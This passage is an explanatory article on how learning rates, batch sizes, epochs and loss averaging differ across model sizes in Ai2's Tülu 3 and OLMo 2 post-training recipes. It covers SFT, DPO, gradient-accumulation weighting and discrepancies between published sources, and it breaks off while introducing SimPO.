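# Learning rates, batch sizes and epochs across model sizes in the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 post-training recipes

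## The training stages and the settings that can be adjusted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's billions of weights (also called parameters) over trillions of tokens so that it predicts each token better from the ones before it. The resulting base model writes fluently but is not much use as an assistant, since it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Post-training then trains the base model to follow instructions.

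Before post-training, the developer has to choose how far to move the weights at each step, how many examples to use per step, and how many times to go through the data. The only sure way to find out whether a setting is good is to train with it and test the result. The cost of a training run grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a run at 70 billion weights costs about ten times as much as the same run at 7 billion. Developers would therefore like to find good settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this works, because most companies publish little about the settings they tried. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, has published a good deal about its settings for two families of models, which span seven sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion weights.

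### The two model families

Tülu 3 is both a post-training recipe and the models Ai2 made by applying it to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Ai2 introduced the versions with 8 and 70 billion weights (8B and 70B) in *Tülu 3* (2024) and added the 405B in *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025). For OLMo 2, Ai2 pretrained the base models itself and then applied the Tülu 3 recipe to them. It announced the 7B and 13B models in *OLMo 2* (2024), five days after the first Tülu 3 release, and the 32B in *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) the following spring.

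| Model | Base model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B and 70B | Llama 3.1 | 21 November 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B and 13B | Ai2's own | 26 November 2024 |
| Tülu 3 405B | Llama 3.1 | 30 January 2025 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2's own | 13 March 2025 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Ai2's own | April 2025 |

The 1B model's name, OLMo-2-0425-1B, dates its release to April 2025. Ai2's *OLMo Release notes* (2024) state that a model's name includes the month and year of its release, and Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* spells out the month. In its May 2025 newsletter, Ai2 (2025) described the 1B as completing the family and giving "a more complete picture of how our recipe scales".

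The OLMo 2 models differ in architecture and training data as well as number of weights, which matters for any comparison between them. According to Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B*, the 1B and 7B base models trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the 13B on 5 trillion and the 32B on 6 trillion. The 13B and 32B have the same width (each layer represents a token as 5,120 numbers), but the 13B has 40 layers and the 32B has 64. These two models also had different post-training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7B and 13B learned from a set of 939,104 prompts with example answers. For the 32B and 1B, Ai2 cut this to 866,138, partly by removing synthetic mathematics problems on which a model's repeated answers did not reach a majority.

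The recipe stayed much the same when Ai2 moved it from Llama 3.1 to the first OLMo 2 models. Most of the changes to the first two stages were to the learning rate.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage of post-training. The developer collects prompts, each with an example of a good answer, and trains the base model to reproduce the answers. For Tülu 3, Ai2 gathered 939,344 prompts, 57% from public sources and the rest synthetic. Two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the answers for the new synthetic sets.

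One step of SFT goes as follows. The model receives a prompt $x$ and the example answer $y$, and for every token of the answer it computes a probability, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The training program then computes a loss, a number that is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really occur:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

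Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its current weights $\theta$, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one at probability 0.1 adds about 2.3, so the loss comes mainly from tokens to which the model gave low probability. The program then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a slight increase in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

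A single step uses many answers of different lengths, and the program combines their losses either by summing over all tokens or by averaging. This choice, which a later section covers, can change how much each answer counts.

### Direct preference optimisation

SFT shows the model only good answers. The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. To build the pairs for Tülu 3, Ai2 had several models answer each prompt, including its own model after SFT. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 used the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the lower-scoring answers.

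Training begins with two copies of the SFT model. One of them, the reference model, stays frozen; the other is the one that learns. For each pair, the program computes how probable each of the two answers is under each of the two copies. From these four probabilities it gets a log-ratio for each answer $y$:

$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The standard DPO loss depends on the difference between the two log-ratios:

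$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\left(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\right)\right)\right]$$

In these formulas, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the data, and $\beta$ (beta) is a positive number that the developer chooses.

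Each log-ratio measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. Before the first step the two copies are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Suppose that later in training the log-ratio is 2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the loss is about 0.47. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even if the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's log-ratio falls further.

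The setting $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its reference. The gradient from each preference pair contains the factor $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{gap})$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap widens. At a gap of 5, this factor is still 0.38 if $\beta = 0.1$, but less than 0.01 if $\beta = 1$. The larger $\beta$ is, the less the model moves from the reference before a pair loses its influence. A lower learning rate or a shorter run also keeps the model near its starting point, so a DPO learning rate means little without the $\beta$ used with it. The exact form of the loss matters too. Ai2 preferred a length-normalised variant, which divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer.

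The third stage of both recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes answers, a program checks them, and the model receives a reward for each correct one.

### Learning rate, batch size, epochs and seed

The learning rate scales each change to the weights. Its effect depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes. Language models are nearly always trained with Adam or a close variant. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate. If a weight's gradient is steady, the division cancels its magnitude, so a gradient that stays at 0.001 and one that stays at 1,000 produce practically the same step, about as large as the learning rate. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the first average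 stays close to zero and the weight hardly moves.

A learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ therefore changes each weight by up to about 0.00001 per step. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant makes almost no difference under Adam, because the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the update and cancels. Gradient clipping, which caps the overall size of the gradient, can interfere with this cancellation. Adam does not cancel changes to the relative weight of examples within the loss.

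The learning rate changes over a run. Walsh and colleagues used a linear schedule with warm-up for SFT of the OLMo 2 7B. In this schedule, the learning rate rises from near zero to a peak during the first part of the run, then falls linearly to zero. The warm-up gives Adam's running averages time to settle before the steps become large. When a paper gives a single learning rate, that figure is usually the peak.

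An update is one change of the weights. The effective batch size is the number of examples that contribute to one update. The word "effective" is there because the examples rarely fit on one processor at once: five processors that each handle 4 examples at a time, and add up their gradients over five rounds before the weights change, have an effective batch size of 100. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The number of updates follows from the rest:

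$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{effective batch size}}$$

With 1,000 examples, a batch size of 100 and 2 epochs, there are 1,000 × 2 / 100 = 20 updates. If the warm-up takes a tenth of the run, the learning rate peaks at the second update, then falls to half the peak at the eleventh and to zero at the twentieth. Doubling the batch size to 200 leaves only 10 updates, although the model still sees each example twice. Changing the batch size while keeping the learning rate the same therefore changes both the amount of averaging within each update and the total distance the weights can move.

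The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, mainly the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with somewhat different weights and test scores, so differences between settings have to be judged against this spread. Among the SFT runs that Walsh and colleagues list for the 7B model, three have the same number of epochs, learning rate and loss, and presumably differ only in seed. Their average scores were 49.97, 49.74 and 49.59. If one learning rate beats another by 0.2 points with one run each, that is weak evidence that it is better. In the 7B and 13B sweeps (a sweep is a set of runs that differ in one or more settings), Walsh and colleagues used one seed per configuration at first and up to four for the final settings. This is a sensible use of limited compute, but the chosen configuration may have won partly by luck.

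### What it means for a setting to transfer

A setting transfers from one model size to another if the value chosen at the first size is still at or near the best at the second. To make this exact, let $s_B(v)$ be the test score, averaged over seeds, of a model of size $B$ trained with the value $v$, all other settings and the data being equal. The value $v_A$ chosen at size $A$ transfers to $B$ if

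$$s_B(v_A) \geq \max_v s_B(v) - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small margin, reasonably about as large as the differences between seeds.

Because transfer is defined by scores, a setting can transfer between two model sizes even if their best values differ. If the larger model scores 60.0 with its own best learning rate and 59.9 with the smaller model's, reusing the smaller model's rate loses little. Transfer can also work in only one direction. A model that performs about equally well over a wide range of learning rates can use almost any other model's best rate with little loss, but its own best rate may be a poor choice for a more sensitive model.

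Published recipes seldom contain enough runs to check the inequality, and how much we can learn about transfer from a published value depends on how the developer arrived at it. The best evidence is a value that the developer tested against alternatives at the second size and found to be the best there too. Ai2 came close to this with DPO on OLMo 2, where it tried the same five learning rates on the 7B and the 13B. The 7B did best with $1 \times 10^{-6}$ and the 13B with $8 \times 10^{-7}$. A match would have been direct evidence of transfer. Without one, whether the 7B's value was still near enough to the best for the 13B depends on the difference in score. A sweep at a new size is informative about an old value only if it includes that value. For the 32B, Walsh and colleagues selected the settings independently, and the learning rates they tried for SFT included the one they had chosen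 for the 13B but none as high as the 7B's.

Other values were copied. For the reward model, an auxiliary network that scores answers and that the third stage needed at 7B and 13B, Walsh and colleagues used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ at both sizes, with one seed each, and report no sweep. A good result with a copied value shows that the value was workable, but not that it was near the best, because nobody knows how the alternatives would have scored. Copied values look the same in a table of settings as values chosen by a sweep, so it is easy to mistake agreement between two columns for a finding when the value was simply carried over.

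Developers can also change a value by rule of thumb, as Ai2 did with the learning rate for Tülu 3 405B. Extensive tuning at that size would have taken too much compute, so Ai2 followed the principle of "lower learning rates for larger models", in line with earlier practice for Llama. The principle may well be right, but the 405B's lower learning rate is not evidence for it, because Ai2 chose that rate by following the principle. Testing it would have required at least one 405B run at the smaller model's learning rate, with the rest of the recipe unchanged.

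## The published settings for each model size

The Tülu 3 paper gives the final settings for its 8B, 70B and 405B models, and Walsh and colleagues give the learning rates for OLMo 2 at 7B, 13B and 32B. Most other OLMo 2 settings are in the model cards, the documentation pages that accompany the model downloads. Ai2's *OLMo 2 1124 13B DPO* card lists the DPO settings for the 7B and 13B, and another card lists the SFT settings for the same two sizes. Both cards describe early versions of the models, which Ai2 replaced in January 2025.

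In the table, an asterisk marks a value from one of those early cards, which is probably the final model's setting but is unconfirmed. A dash means Walsh and colleagues give no value. The warm-up column gives the share of the run spent on warm-up, and maximum length is the number of tokens beyond which the program truncates an example.

| Stage and model | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Loss | Warm-up | Maximum length | Source |
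|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Tülu 3 8B | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 128 | 2 | sum | 0.03 | 4,096 | Tülu 3 paper |
| SFT, Tülu 3 70B | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 128 | 2 | sum | 0.03 | 4,096 | Tülu 3 paper |
| SFT, Tülu 3 405B | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 256 | 2 | sum | 0.03 | 4,096 | Tülu 3 paper |
| SFT, OLMo 2 1B | – | – | – | – | – | – | Walsh and colleagues |
| SFT, OLMo 2 7B | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 128 | 2* | sum* | 0.03* | 4,096* | Walsh and colleagues; *Ai2 |
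| SFT, OLMo 2 13B | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 128* | 2* | sum* | 0.03* | 4,096* | Walsh and colleagues; *Ai2 |
| SFT, OLMo 2 32B | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | – | – | – | – | – | Walsh and colleagues |
| DPO, Tülu 3 8B | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 128 | 1 | β = 5 | 0.1 | 2,048 | Tülu 3 paper |
| DPO, Tülu 3 70B | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 128 | 1 | β = 5 | 0.1 | 2,048 | Tülu 3 paper |
| DPO, Tülu 3 405B | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 256 | 1 | β = 5 | 0.1 | 2,048 | Tülu 3 paper |
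| DPO, OLMo 2 1B | – | – | – | – | – | – | Walsh and colleagues |
| DPO, OLMo 2 7B | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 128* | 1* | β = 5* | 0.1* | 2,048* | Walsh and colleagues; *Ai2 |
| DPO, OLMo 2 13B | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 128* | 1* | β = 5* | 0.1* | 2,048* | Walsh and colleagues; *Ai2 |
| DPO, OLMo 2 32B | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | – | – | – | – | – | Walsh and colleagues |

The β of 5 is for length-normalised DPO, which divides the log-ratio by the answer's length, so it is on a different scale from the 0.1 common in standard DPO. For a 200-token answer, a β of 5 multiplies the undivided log-ratio by 5/200, or 0.025.

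Most of the variation in the table is in the learning rates. In Tülu 3, the SFT and DPO rates both fall by a factor of 2.5 between 8B and 70B and stay the same at 405B, where Ai2 doubled the batch size instead. The SFT rate is ten times the DPO rate at every size. In OLMo 2, the SFT rate falls fivefold from 7B to 32B, but the DPO rate dips slightly at 13B and then rises to twice the 7B value at 32B. The ratio of the SFT rate to the DPO rate falls from 20 at 7B to about 6 at 13B and 2 at 32B, so Ai2 did not use one rule to set the rates for both stages.

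### The retraining of January 2025

Published settings for the OLMo 2 7B and 13B conflict. Most of the differences come from a fault in how Ai2 prepared the text for post-training.

A tokenizer turns text into tokens in two steps. First, in pre-tokenization, fixed rules cut the text into chunks such as words, punctuation marks and groups of digits. Then the tokenizer splits each chunk into tokens from its vocabulary, and no token can span two chunks. Changing the pre-tokenization rules can therefore change how a sentence is tokenized, even if the vocabulary stays the same. For example, a rule that cuts numbers into groups of three digits turns 12345 into 123 and 45, while a rule without that limit leaves it whole for the second step.

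Walsh and colleagues report that the first OLMo 2 instruct models split text into tokens by somewhat different rules from the base models, both in training and in use, because the base models' rules were lost in post-training. *OLMo 2 Preview Post-trained Models*, Ai2's page for the old versions, explains that their tokenizer did not use the "fast" implementation in Hugging Face's software library. Ai2 noticed the mismatch soon after the November release and retrained the models. In a notice dated 3 January 2025 on its *OLMo-2-1124-13B-SFT* page, Ai2 tells users that the new models have taken over the old names and that the old models remain available with "-preview" added to their names.

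Ai2 reused the model names when it retrained, so a description of "OLMo-2-1124-13B-SFT" from December 2024 refers to different weights from the model that now has that name. A comparison of the preview cards with the rates that Walsh and colleagues mark as final shows that Ai2 also changed three of the four learning rates. The average scores below come from the model cards before and after the change.

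| Model | Preview learning rate | Final learning rate | Preview score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B SFT | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| 13B SFT | $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 55.7 | 55.3 |
| 7B DPO | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 55.0 | 54.2 |
| 13B DPO | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 61.0 | 60.6 |

(Scores from the cards are not comparable with those in the OLMo 2 paper. The paper has 51.4 for the final 7B SFT model, and nearly all of the difference comes from the safety tests, where the same model gets 94.6 in the paper and 82.1 on the card.)

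No score moved by as much as a point, and three of the four fell slightly. Because the tokenization and the learning rates changed together, we can't separate their effects on the scores. The change in rates does show that a published rate is only loosely tied to a model's size. The preview and final versions used the same base models, and Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-13B-SFT-Preview* names the same SFT dataset that Walsh and colleagues used for the final models. Yet the SFT rate for the 7B was 1.3 times the 13B's in the preview versions and 4 times the 13B's in the final ones. A rule for scaling the rate with model size would therefore be very different depending on which pair it was based on.

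### Conflicts between the sources

The worst conflict is within the OLMo 2 paper itself and concerns the learning rate for SFT of the 7B model. The paper's account of how the settings were chosen marks $2 \times 10^{-5}$ as the final learning rate. It also refers readers to a table for the final model's optimised settings, but that table has no run at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and its best run used $1 \times 10^{-5}$.

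The paper's table almost certainly records the search that led to the preview model. Ai2's early card for the 7B SFT model lists ten test results that average 49.97, exactly the score of the table's top run. The retrained model's ten results average 50.17, which matches no run in the table. Walsh and colleagues also write that they ran their SFT and DPO sweeps on earlier development checkpoints. If the table does come from that search, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ is the right figure for the model that people download today, and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for its predecessor.

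The paper gives a final SFT learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 13B, but some sources still list $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ under the final model's name. One is PromptLayer's *OLMo-2-1124-13B-SFT*, a third-party description of the model. Its rate is the preview model's, and Ai2 lists the same rate on its preview card. The description also includes the scores Ai2 reported for the preview version of the 13B Instruct model, which were 77.5 for safety and 68.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After the retraining, those scores became 79.1 and 68.5.

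The discrepancy in the 7B's DPO learning rate has the same explanation. The model card for Ai2's *OLMo 2 1124 7B DPO Preview* lists $8 \times 10^{-7}$ for both sizes, whereas the paper lists $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 7B. The preview card isn't good evidence that one DPO rate suits both sizes, because Ai2 then stopped using a shared rate.

The retraining does not settle the batch size for SFT of the 7B. Ai2's preview card has 64 for the 7B and 128 for the 13B. The caption of the paper's table has 128, although the top run in that table appears to be the very model that the card describes. One of the two must be wrong, and it matters which. With 939,104 prompts and 2 epochs, a batch size of 64 gives about 29,350 updates and a batch size of 128 about 14,670. A learning rate that rises linearly to its peak and falls linearly to zero averages half the peak, so the summed learning rate (the rate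 added up over all updates, a rough measure of how far training can move the weights) is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{peak learning rate} \times \text{updates}$$

If the card is right, the preview model had $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-5} \times 29{,}350 \approx 0.147$. The final model also had 0.147, because it used twice the learning rate but, with a batch size of 128, half as many updates. Doubling the learning rate would then only have offset the doubled batch size. If the caption is right, the preview model had only 0.073, and Ai2 doubled this value for the final model by doubling the learning rate.

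The same caption lists a warm-up ratio of 0.3, which would mean that the learning rate rose for almost a third of the run. This is probably a typo for 0.03, the value in the preview card and in Ai2's published command for SFT of the Tülu 3 8B. It is also the default in both SFT programs described in Ai2's documentation, *Supervised finetuning (SFT)*. Even if 0.3 were correct, it would hardly affect the comparison of learning rates between sizes. By the formula above, the length of the warm-up changes how early in the run the large steps come but not the summed learning rate.

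The last conflict is in the Tülu 3 paper. According to its text, Ai2 increased the batch size for DPO of the 70B, but its table of DPO settings lists 128 for both the 8B and the 70B. The table above uses 128 because the text gives no other number. The batch size affects how much gentler the 70B's training was. For the same number of preference pairs, the 70B's summed learning rate was 2.5 times lower than the 8B's if both used a batch size of 128, and 5 times lower if the 70B used 256.

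Ai2's SFT command for Tülu 3 8B has the same learning rate, schedule, warm-up, number of epochs and maximum length as the paper. The command leaves the number of examples per processor as a variable, so the batch size can't be checked from it. The run used 64 processes, so a batch size of 128 would mean two examples per process in each update.

### Missing values

The largest gap in the table is for the OLMo 2 1B. Walsh and colleagues report that it followed a "very similar" recipe to the 7B and 13B, and they give its scores (36.9 after SFT and 40.6 after DPO) but not its learning rates. Ai2's SFT documentation lists scripts for reproducing the Tülu 3 8B and the OLMo 2 7B, 13B and 32B, but not the 1B. Ai2 trained the 1B and the 32B on the same SFT dataset, so a learning rate for each would have let readers compare the rates across a 32-fold difference in size without a change of SFT data.

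For the 32B, Walsh and colleagues give both learning rates but no specific batch size, number of epochs or β. The caption that gives the SFT batch size as 128 refers to "SFT models" in general, so it may cover the 32B too, but the table it accompanies lists only 7B runs. The paper gives no DPO batch size, β or number of epochs for any model size. The asterisked values for the 7B and 13B are probably right, since they match those for the Tülu 3 8B and Ai2 had little reason to change them because of a tokenizer. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Ai2's documentation for its DPO program, lists the length-normalised loss as the default, so the 32B and 1B likely used it as well. β is harder to guess at those sizes, and without it the 32B's high DPO learning rate is difficult to interpret.

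The defaults in Ai2's training programs are not the recipe, so they cannot reliably fill such gaps. The older SFT program has a default learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is the final value for the OLMo 2 7B but four times the value for the Tülu 3 8B. The newer one defaults to $8 \times 10^{-5}$ and 3 epochs, a combination that Ai2 reports for none of the seven models. Its default dataset is the one Ai2 trained the OLMo 2 7B and 13B on, so a user who runs the program with its defaults would train on the published data with a learning rate four times the highest in the table.

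## How the loss is averaged over tokens

The learning rates in the table above are comparable only if the recipes give long answers the same weight in the loss. Two recipes with the same data, batch size and learning rate can still train differently if one gives long answers more weight. In SFT, that weight depends on how the program adds up the loss over a batch, and in DPO, it depends on how the loss formula handles the length of each answer in a pair.

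### Gradient accumulation

Gradient accumulation adds up gradients over several rounds when a batch doesn't fit in memory. Ai2's *Tulu3 Reproduction* lists two rounds per update for SFT of the Tülu 3 8B. Splitting a batch into rounds should not change the result. In *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, muellerzr (2024) explains that developers assume a batch size of 8 with four rounds is exactly equivalent to a batch size of 32 without accumulation.

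For language models this was often false, because of how programs computed the average. Suppose that a batch has two answers, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens and total losses $l_1$ and $l_2$. If the program processes both at once and takes the mean over tokens, the loss is

$$L = \frac{l_1 + l_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

If it processes them one at a time and then averages the two means, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{l_1}{n_1} + \frac{l_2}{n_2}\right)$$

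Ai2 explains the problem with these two formulas. The upper one gives every token the same weight, and the lower one gives every answer the same weight.

If a 50-token answer has a total loss of 100 and a 450-token answer has a total loss of 450, their mean loss is 550/500 = 1.1 when they are processed together. When they are processed separately, their means are 2 and 1, which average to 1.5. The token weights also differ. Together, each token has a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. Separately, each token in the short answer has a weight of 1/(2 × 50) = 0.01, and each token in the long answer has a weight of 1/(2 × 450), about 0.0011. A token in the short answer then counts nine times as much as one in the long answer, and the short answer's share of the total weight rises from 10% to 50%.

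With a mean loss, the weight of each example can depend on how the hardware splits the batch, even if the batch size stays the same. Ai2 advises users with only 8 processors to keep the batch size at 128 by running 16 rounds with one example per processor. This would preserve the example weights even under a mean loss, since each example would still have its own average. But a user whose processors could each hold 16 examples might reach 128 in a single round instead. The program would then average over groups of 16, and long answers would count for more within each group.

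Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, tested the problem for Unsloth, a fine-tuning program. They kept the effective batch size at 16 and processed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples at a time. Runs that processed fewer examples at a time, and so accumulated gradients over more steps, had higher training loss. Accumulating the gradients at higher precision gave the same result, which counts against the popular explanation that rounding error was the cause. When they summed the losses instead of averaging them, the loss curves matched.

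They also give a proof that accumulation always raises the loss, but it assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of length. If the long answer in the example above had a loss of 2 per token and the short one a loss of 1, processing them separately would lower the mean from 1.9 to 1.5. In general, the two calculations differ when the texts have different lengths.

Daniel and Michael trace the discovery of the fault to 2021, though it attracted little attention until October 2024. Hugging Face acknowledges in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) that the fault had been in Transformers, its widely used library, for some time. Many learning rates published before October 2024 may therefore come from runs in which each example's weight depended on how many examples fitted on a processor.

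### The change to sum loss

Ai2 found the problem early in its work on Tülu 3, when SFT models trained with its own code performed differently from models trained in other settings. It switched to a sum loss, which adds up the loss over all tokens without dividing the total. This gives every token the same weight, however the code splits the batch.

Hugging Face kept the mean but corrected how it is calculated. Its code now adds up the loss over all rounds and divides once, by the total number of tokens in them. This differs slightly from using the sum. The corrected mean gives every batch equal weight, so a token in a batch of 60,000 tokens counts for less than a token in a batch of 40,000. With the sum, every token in the whole run counts equally, and the larger batch produces a gradient about one and a half times as large. With 128 examples per batch, the token totals probably don't vary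 enough for this to matter much.

To check the new set-up, Ai2 fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on the SFT data from Tülu 2, the previous version of the recipe, using both sum and mean losses and a range of learning rates. A sum loss with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ gave the best average score. Ai2 also found that weighting all tokens equally was generally better on its early data mixtures. In its later runs on OLMo 2 7B, the mean loss again scored lower than the sum loss.

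The final Tülu 3 8B was trained with the same learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, but from a newer base model (Llama 3.1) and on different data. The published comparison is good evidence for choosing the loss and the learning rate together, but weaker evidence that $5 \times 10^{-6}$ was the best rate for the model Ai2 released.

Ai2's model card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B SFT* lists the sum loss for both the 8B and the 70B, so the type of loss can't explain why the 70B's learning rate is 2.5 times lower. Learning rates from older recipes are harder to compare. *OLMo* (2024), which describes Ai2's first OLMo model, gives an SFT learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the final rate for the OLMo 2 7B. Its list of settings doesn't include the type of loss, so readers can't tell from it how much of the tenfold difference comes from the loss and how much from the base model and the data.

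### Why the learning rate depends on the loss

Ai2 notes that the sum loss "requires an adjustment to learning rates" but doesn't explain why. With plain gradient descent the reason would be obvious. There, the step is the gradient times the learning rate, so summing over 50,000 tokens instead of averaging would make every step 50,000 times larger. But Adam, as an earlier section explained, cancels any constant factor in the loss, or almost. Its full update for one weight is

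$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is the running average of the gradients, $v$ is the running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. If the loss grows by a factor $c$, then $m$ becomes $cm$ and $\sqrt{v}$ becomes $c\sqrt{v}$. Dividing top and bottom by $c$ gives

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon/c}$$

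Only $\epsilon$ has changed, and it is rarely large enough to matter. A gradient with an overall length of 1, spread evenly over 8 billion weights, is about $10^{-5}$ per weight, a thousand times larger than $\epsilon$. Some weights have much smaller gradients, and the sum loss would let those move a little faster, but this alone seems unlikely to require a new learning rate. Weight decay, a pull towards zero that some programs add to the loss, could also make the cancellation inexact, but Ai2's commands set it to zero.

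The change in each example's weight is a better explanation, because it isn't a constant factor that Adam would cancel. In the example with 50 and 450 tokens, going from separate averages to a sum raises the long answer's share of the gradient from 50% to 90%. This in effect changes the data mixture, and the best learning rate can differ between mixtures.

When a few tokens carry much of the weight, the average gradient is also noisier, as if it were taken over fewer tokens. Under the simplifying assumption that token gradients are independent and equally variable, the average over the 500 unequally weighted tokens would be as noisy as one over 180 equally weighted tokens. Adam takes smaller steps when a gradient keeps changing sign, so at the same learning rate the noisier loss moves the model's parameters less far in any consistent direction. Whether the best learning rate goes up or down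 as a result depends on the data, so a developer has to test this, as Ai2 did.

Gradient clipping could be another cause. If the gradient's norm exceeds a threshold (often 1), clipping scales the gradient down to that threshold. If the gradient of a mean loss has a norm of 0.5, clipping leaves it unchanged. With a summed loss over 50,000 tokens, the norm is 25,000, so clipping scales the gradient down to 1, and it does the same for nearly every other batch in the run. All batches then enter Adam's running averages with the same norm, and a batch with an unusually large gradient counts no more than the rest. A developer who switched from a mean to a summed loss but kept the same threshold would therefore also have changed how much each batch counts relative to the others.

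It is unclear whether Tülu 3 used clipping. Ai2's published commands set no threshold, but they load a configuration file for DeepSpeed, the library that spreads the training over many processors, and such a file can set one. Indirect evidence suggests it did not. *OLMo* lists a clipping value of 0, which normally means no clipping, for both SFT and DPO, and clipping is off by default in the newer SFT program that Ai2 now recommends. If Tülu 3 did not use clipping either, the main remaining reason for the adjustment is the new weighting of the examples.

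### Length normalisation in DPO

Accumulation does much less harm in DPO, where the program computes one loss for each pair of answers and averages over pairs, so every round with the same number of pairs counts equally. The question of length arises inside the formula. Standard DPO uses the log-probability of a whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer can build up a large log-ratio from small changes at each token. Write $r_w$ for the log-ratio of the preferred answer and $r_l$ for that of the rejected one. The length-normalised loss divides each by the number of tokens in its answer, $|y_w|$ or $|y_l|$:

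$$L_{\text{norm}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\frac{r_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{r_l}{|y_l|}\right)\right)\right]$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, and the larger it is, the less influence the pair still has on training.

Suppose that the preferred answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 400, and that training so far has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The model has not learned to favour either answer. The total log-ratios are 100 × 0.05 = 5 and 400 × 0.05 = 20. Standard DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ gives a margin of

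$$0.1 \times (5 - 20) = -1.5$$

The normalised loss with $\beta = 5$ gives

$$5 \times \left(\frac{5}{100} - \frac{20}{400}\right) = 0$$

Standard DPO gives this pair a loss of about 1.70, as if the model had made a serious mistake, although the answers differ only in length. The normalised loss is 0.69, the same as before the first update, as if the model hadn't learned the pair yet. If the preferred answer were the long one, the standard margin would be +1.5, and the model would appear to have learned a preference when it had only made every token a little more likely. Standard DPO therefore rewards a model for favouring long answers, which is why Ai2 expected normalisation to help counter the length bias in human and model preferences.

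Normalisation also changes how the gradient is divided between the two answers. Standard DPO gives every token in a pair the same weight, so the rejected answer in the example has four times the total weight of the preferred one. The normalised loss gives the two answers equal total weight, so each token of the short answer counts four times as much as a token of the long one. Ai2 therefore weights tokens equally in SFT but weights the two answers in a pair equally in DPO, which is another reason not to carry a learning rate over from one stage to the other.

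### Where the normalised loss comes from

Ai2 gives two accounts of the origin of this loss. In a footnote, it credits the original DPO paper with proposing the loss and a later paper with finding settings that made it work. In its table captions, it credits only the later paper. The original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), does not divide by length in the loss it derives, the gradient or the printed code, and its default $\beta$ is 0.1, so it is unclear why Ai2 credits it in the footnote.

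The later paper is by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*. SimPO's loss divides the log-probability of each answer by its length, but it has no reference model, and it requires the preferred answer to lead by a fixed amount $\gamma$:

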